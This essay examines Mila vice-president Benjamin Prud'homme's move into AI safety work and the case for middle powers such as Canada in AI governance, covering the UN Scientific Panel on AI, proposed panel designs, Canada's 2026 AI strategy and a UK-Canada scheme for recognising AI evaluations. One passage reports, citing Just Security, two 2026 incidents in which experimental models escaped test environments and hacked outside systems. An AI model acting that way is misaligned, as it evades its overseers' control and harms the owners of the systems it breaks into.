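| November 2026 | Vice-President for public policy, safety and global affairs (in French) | Mila |

Sometime between April and October 2024, "Safety" replaced "Society" in Prud'homme's title. But the interim safety report had already named him in May 2024, so he may well have been doing safety work under the old title. He also sat on a panel that year after a keynote on the geopolitics of AI. The other panellists included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control of AI, and Dan Nechita, who had led technical negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The programme doesn't record what Prud'homme said.

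He continued to work on equality under his new title. He and Ricaurte Quijano launched the GPAI report in November 2024, when Mila was already calling him its vice-president for safety, and the essay came out in December. The first full safety report followed in January 2025.

One possible explanation is that he changed his mind about which risks matter most. The 2023 chapter he co-wrote left out loss of control and his 2025 talk included it, but the talk presented other people's findings. He has published nothing under his own name that ranks the dangers of advanced AI above exclusion, or the reverse. SCAI's April 2025 biography of him still listed the same interests as his OECD.AI profile, but it largely copied that text, so it is weak evidence that his interests had not changed.

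More likely, he added a subject. The two fields also overlapped more than their labels suggest. Both the interim report and the 2025 edition have sections on bias and on the global divide in AI, so someone concerned mainly with marginalised groups could still find plenty to do there. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They did so partly to complement the UN Scientific Panel, which they expected to cover broader concerns. There is no record of whether Prud'homme supported the change.

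Mila changed as well. Its founder took on the safety report after Bletchley Park, its share of the secretariat grew from one person to five, and by January 2026 it had an AI Safety Studio. Employers often put a large new project in somebody's title, whatever that person thinks. "Safety" is missing from Prud'homme's title in Mila's 2026 conference programme and from the one CORIM used that year, but it was still in Mila's French profile in November. If Mila uses the word this inconsistently, its addition to his title in 2024 can't show that his views had changed. Most likely, Mila took on safety work and gave some of it to a vice-president who already knew how international bodies operate, and who continued his work on equality.

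## Middle powers and the United Nations: what role for Canada

Prud'homme ended his September 2025 talk with the question of who should govern AI. According to the organisers' summary, published by IVADO, he wanted middle powers and multilateral organisations involved. He also said that AI doesn't affect every region equally, and that for many people in the Global South, access, inequality and the priorities of particular sectors matter more than large language models.

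The organisers also wrote in a short article about the workshop, IVADO's *Shaping the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), that he "advocated for strengthened multilateral cooperation". This goes further than their longer summary, since a person can want the UN involved without wanting to expand its role.

### The steps of the argument

Neither account contains a complete argument. He would need roughly the following steps to argue from a changing world order to a role for countries like Canada.

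| Step | Is he on record as saying it? |
|---|---|
| The world order is changing profoundly | Yes, in his own abstract |
| How AI turns out depends on what societies and governments choose | Yes, in the organisers' summary |
| Regions have different problems, and many in the Global South care more about access and inequality than about language models | Yes, in the organisers' summary |
| Left to themselves, the superpowers would neglect everyone else's interests | No |
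| Middle powers and multilateral bodies have enough influence to change the result | No |
| So governance discussions should involve them, and should be inclusive | Yes, in the organisers' summary |

He may have said the missing steps aloud, or thought them too obvious to mention. The step about neglect is plausible, although a superpower competing for allies has some reason to offer poorer countries cheap AI. The step about influence is much more doubtful, and if middle powers can't change anything, involving them is only a courtesy.

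The argument also covers both middle powers and poorer countries, whose interests can differ. Canada wants to depend less on American technology, while a poorer country may want the cheapest good model available, wherever it comes from. Giving Canada a seat therefore doesn't ensure that a country like Kenya is represented. A body like the UN General Assembly would help because every member state has a vote, and this may be why Prud'homme mentioned multilateral organisations alongside middle powers.

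His remark about language models also needs a qualification. A country can have other priorities and still be exposed to the risks of the most capable AI systems. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack even if no one in Kenya builds AI.

His 2026 interview with CORIM also covered whether Quebec, an early leader in AI, was still well placed in the global race. CORIM's written introduction gives the questions but not his answers.

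### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN Scientific Panel is a good test of whether smaller countries have influence. An advisory body to the UN secretary-general proposed it, and governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the long negotiations over its terms, according to Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025, as the United Nations' *FAQ* confirms. Neither country has a leading AI company, yet they helped shape a permanent panel of scientists, though they did not influence the companies that build AI.

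Catherine Régis, Prud'homme's co-editor on the UNESCO book, explained the panel's mandate at the same Montreal workshop. The General Assembly appoints the 40 members, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The members review existing research and publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. Régis regretted that governments had excluded military AI. TradeArabia reported that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for places.

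The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chaired the work. The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, according to Mila. They found that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. They also judged the evidence on AI's macroeconomic effects and environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to train the most capable systems, according to The Next Web's account of the findings (2026).

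The experts made no policy recommendations, because they wanted to keep politics out of their work, but they described the same "evidence dilemma" that Prud'homme presented in Montreal. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so governments shouldn't treat the two reports as wholly independent confirmation of each other.

The panel has members from 37 countries, which goes some way towards the inclusion Prud'homme asked for, but they are unpaid. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that scientists in the Global South may already have too few resources in their existing jobs to take on more. For much the same reason, the policy guide from Prud'homme's equality project had recommended paying people who take part in consultations.

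The AEI writer also asks whether the UN wants the best research on safe and trustworthy AI, or wants to spread AI's benefits in line with its development goals. The question is fair because a panel of 40 part-time members can't study everything. But if Prud'homme is right about what matters to the Global South, a panel that studied only the most advanced models would leave out the subjects many governments most want to know about.

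### Scientific rigour and political support

In January 2025, before governments had settled the panel's design, Mila held a round table on the options, and in March it published a policy paper. On its web page *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion*, Mila describes the paper's recommendations as ways to ensure the panel's scientific independence, legitimacy and policy relevance. The description doesn't list the recommendations or name an author, so it doesn't show which design Prud'homme preferred.

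Those three aims are in tension. Independent scientists can write what they like, but governments may ignore them. Governments have more reason to use a text they have approved, but approving it also gives them more chances to weaken it.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to get some of both. They are political scientists writing for an AI governance group at Oxford, and they thanked Anna Jahn, who worked on Mila's recommendations, for her feedback. In their three-layer design, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The committee would oversee four working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development.

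Each working group would report twice a year, and the experts would combine the groups' findings into an annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent by itself, but changing the wording would require the support of two-thirds of the council. The council would also approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to agree to change the experts' text, so even a bloc of 20 couldn't remove an awkward finding. But the same rule would let 14 states block the whole report. Morse and colleagues accept more political involvement than the safety report allows because they expect states to publicise and use a report they have approved. They rejected the consensus rule of the UN's climate panel partly because an annual report on AI has to come out much faster.

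The General Assembly chose a simpler design, with one panel of 40 experts and no council of states to amend their report. This protects the text from governments, but it makes the members' own interests matter more. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel has yet to settle how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Régis had already listed conflicts of interest among the open questions in September 2025, although the resolution requires members to disclose them.

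The proposed Oxford working group on accessibility would have suited Prud'homme's concerns well, because it would have studied how countries train workers, adopt AI and build their own capacity. It would have had equal status with the group on capabilities and risks. There is no record of what he thought of the idea.

### Canada as go-between or coalition builder

Bengio gave Parliament a more specific case for Canada in 2024. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called Canada "less threatening" than the United States, which he noted also has a lot of business at stake. He thought Canada could more easily reach agreement with Europeans and with developing countries unhappy about the direction of AI, and could help in the contest between the United States and China.

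The idea is that countries will trust a mediator with less to gain. This has some merit, but a country that threatens nobody also has little to bargain with. Bengio added that Canada should do its share at home, and pointed to a bill then before Parliament. The bill failed, which makes it harder for Canadian diplomats to ask other countries to adopt rules.

Prime Minister Mark Carney was blunter at Davos in January 2026. According to the text his office published, he said that middle powers negotiate from weakness when they deal with a dominant power alone, and so "must act together". He wanted different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said, Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant cloud companies. He described the UN and similar institutions as under threat and called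 his approach "not naive multilateralism".

Prud'homme gave his talk four months before Carney's speech, and none of his published remarks respond to it. Both men see the world order as broken or changing and want middle powers to do more. But Prud'homme mentioned multilateral organisations and the Global South in the same passage as middle powers, while Carney's partners on AI are democracies that already agree with Canada. A small group of countries can settle a common standard in months, but it will tend to leave out the countries whose priorities Prud'homme was worried about. Carney did say, however, that some of his coalitions would include most of the world's nations.

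### What middle powers can't reach

*A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, a legal commentary in Just Security on Canada's 2026 AI strategy, raises the hardest objection, which is that Canada and other middle powers can't regulate the laboratories building the most advanced AI because the companies aren't registered or based in those countries. It cites two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which experimental models at OpenAI and then Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked into outside systems. A Canadian rule on selling or using AI wouldn't have applied, since neither company had put its model on sale.

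The writers overstate this a little. They count the United Kingdom as a middle power, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls DeepMind the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States. A large market can also make up for not having such a laboratory. The Just Security writers accept that the European Union could influence companies elsewhere, because firms often adopt European rules worldwide to avoid running two systems.

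Canada has neither, so the objection largely holds for Canada acting alone. It applies less to what Prud'homme is recorded as saying, that middle powers should take part in governance discussions, not that they could control the laboratories themselves. The Just Security writers believe the gravest risks will eventually need a treaty or global institutions. Middle powers could help negotiate a treaty, as Costa Rica and Spain did with the panel, but one without the United States would leave out most of the laboratories that matter.

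Another objection is that Canada hasn't decided what it wants from other countries. Its AI strategy, "AI for All", came out on 4 June 2026. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Branka Marijan, a senior fellow at the Canadian think tank CIGI, credits the strategy with recognising Canada's dependence on foreign technology but complains that it treats AI mainly as a domestic economic matter. She likes its plan to expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a partnership with Germany and other like-minded countries. She wants Canada to use such partnerships for shared computing, joint research and common standards, and to name the international forums where it means to lead.

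Marijan adds that managing military AI will require talks with states whose values differ sharply from Canada's, like the talks between Cold War rivals. This supports Prud'homme's pairing of middle powers with multilateral bodies, since a group of friendly democracies would exclude China. His approach still leaves a gap, because the UN panel can't examine military AI.

### Recognising each other's tests

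A proposal from Mila and CETaS, a British research centre on technology and security, offers a concrete case for testing these objections. Britain and Canada would decide when each could rely on the other's evaluations of AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Mila's summary lists no authors, and it is unconfirmed whether Prud'homme contributed to the paper.

The model is aviation, where two countries can agree to share the certification of aircraft and parts so that one regulator needn't repeat all of the other's work. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) describes such agreements on its page *International Co-operation*. Britain already has one with Canada, according to the CAA's *Strengthening aviation safety through bilateral arrangements*.

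For AI, the proposal has three "traffic-light" levels that determine when a partner's findings can satisfy domestic requirements, though each country keeps the final decision. Suppose a utility in Ontario wants to buy an AI system that helps run an electricity grid, and a British evaluator has already tested the system. At the green level, Canadian officials would presumably accept the British results. At amber, they might add tests for local conditions, such as a harsher winter, and at red, they would do their own evaluation.

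Canada and the UK have a basis for working together on AI safety. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), they agreed to exchange staff, share priority access to British computing power and run joint research. Both also belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that the UK government coordinates.

But an AI evaluation is harder to transfer than an aircraft certificate, because a developer can update a model every few weeks, while an aircraft design stays fixed until the maker applies to change it. The result also depends on how much effort testers put into finding what the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that an evaluation may aim to find a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and wants evaluators to explain their choices well enough for others to replicate the results. A Canadian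 official who mistook a test of expected use for a worst-case test could approve a system that nobody had adequately tested against attacks.

Canada also needs testing requirements that the British results could satisfy, because mutual recognition would save work only where a regulator already requires a test. According to the Just Security article, Canada's framework has no clear oversight authority and no specific way to enforce rules on private companies. Federal agencies must assess their own automated decisions, but a private utility could in many cases ignore a test result, whether the system passed or failed.

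The scheme would do nothing about a model that escapes during development, so it does not answer the Just Security objection. It could help at the point of sale. A company that wants to sell to British and Canadian utilities would have a reason to submit to one demanding test instead of two, and the two countries together are a bigger customer than Canada alone. Britain and Canada could start without the full AI foreign policy that Marijan wants, but they would need something like it to decide whom to admit next.

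Kenya would be an interesting candidate because it belongs to the same evaluation network. Kenyan officials with few testers of their own could save a lot of work by using British or Canadian results. They would still need to know whether a system works in Swahili or on a less reliable power grid, and they would have no say in the tests unless Britain and Canada included them when designing the scheme.
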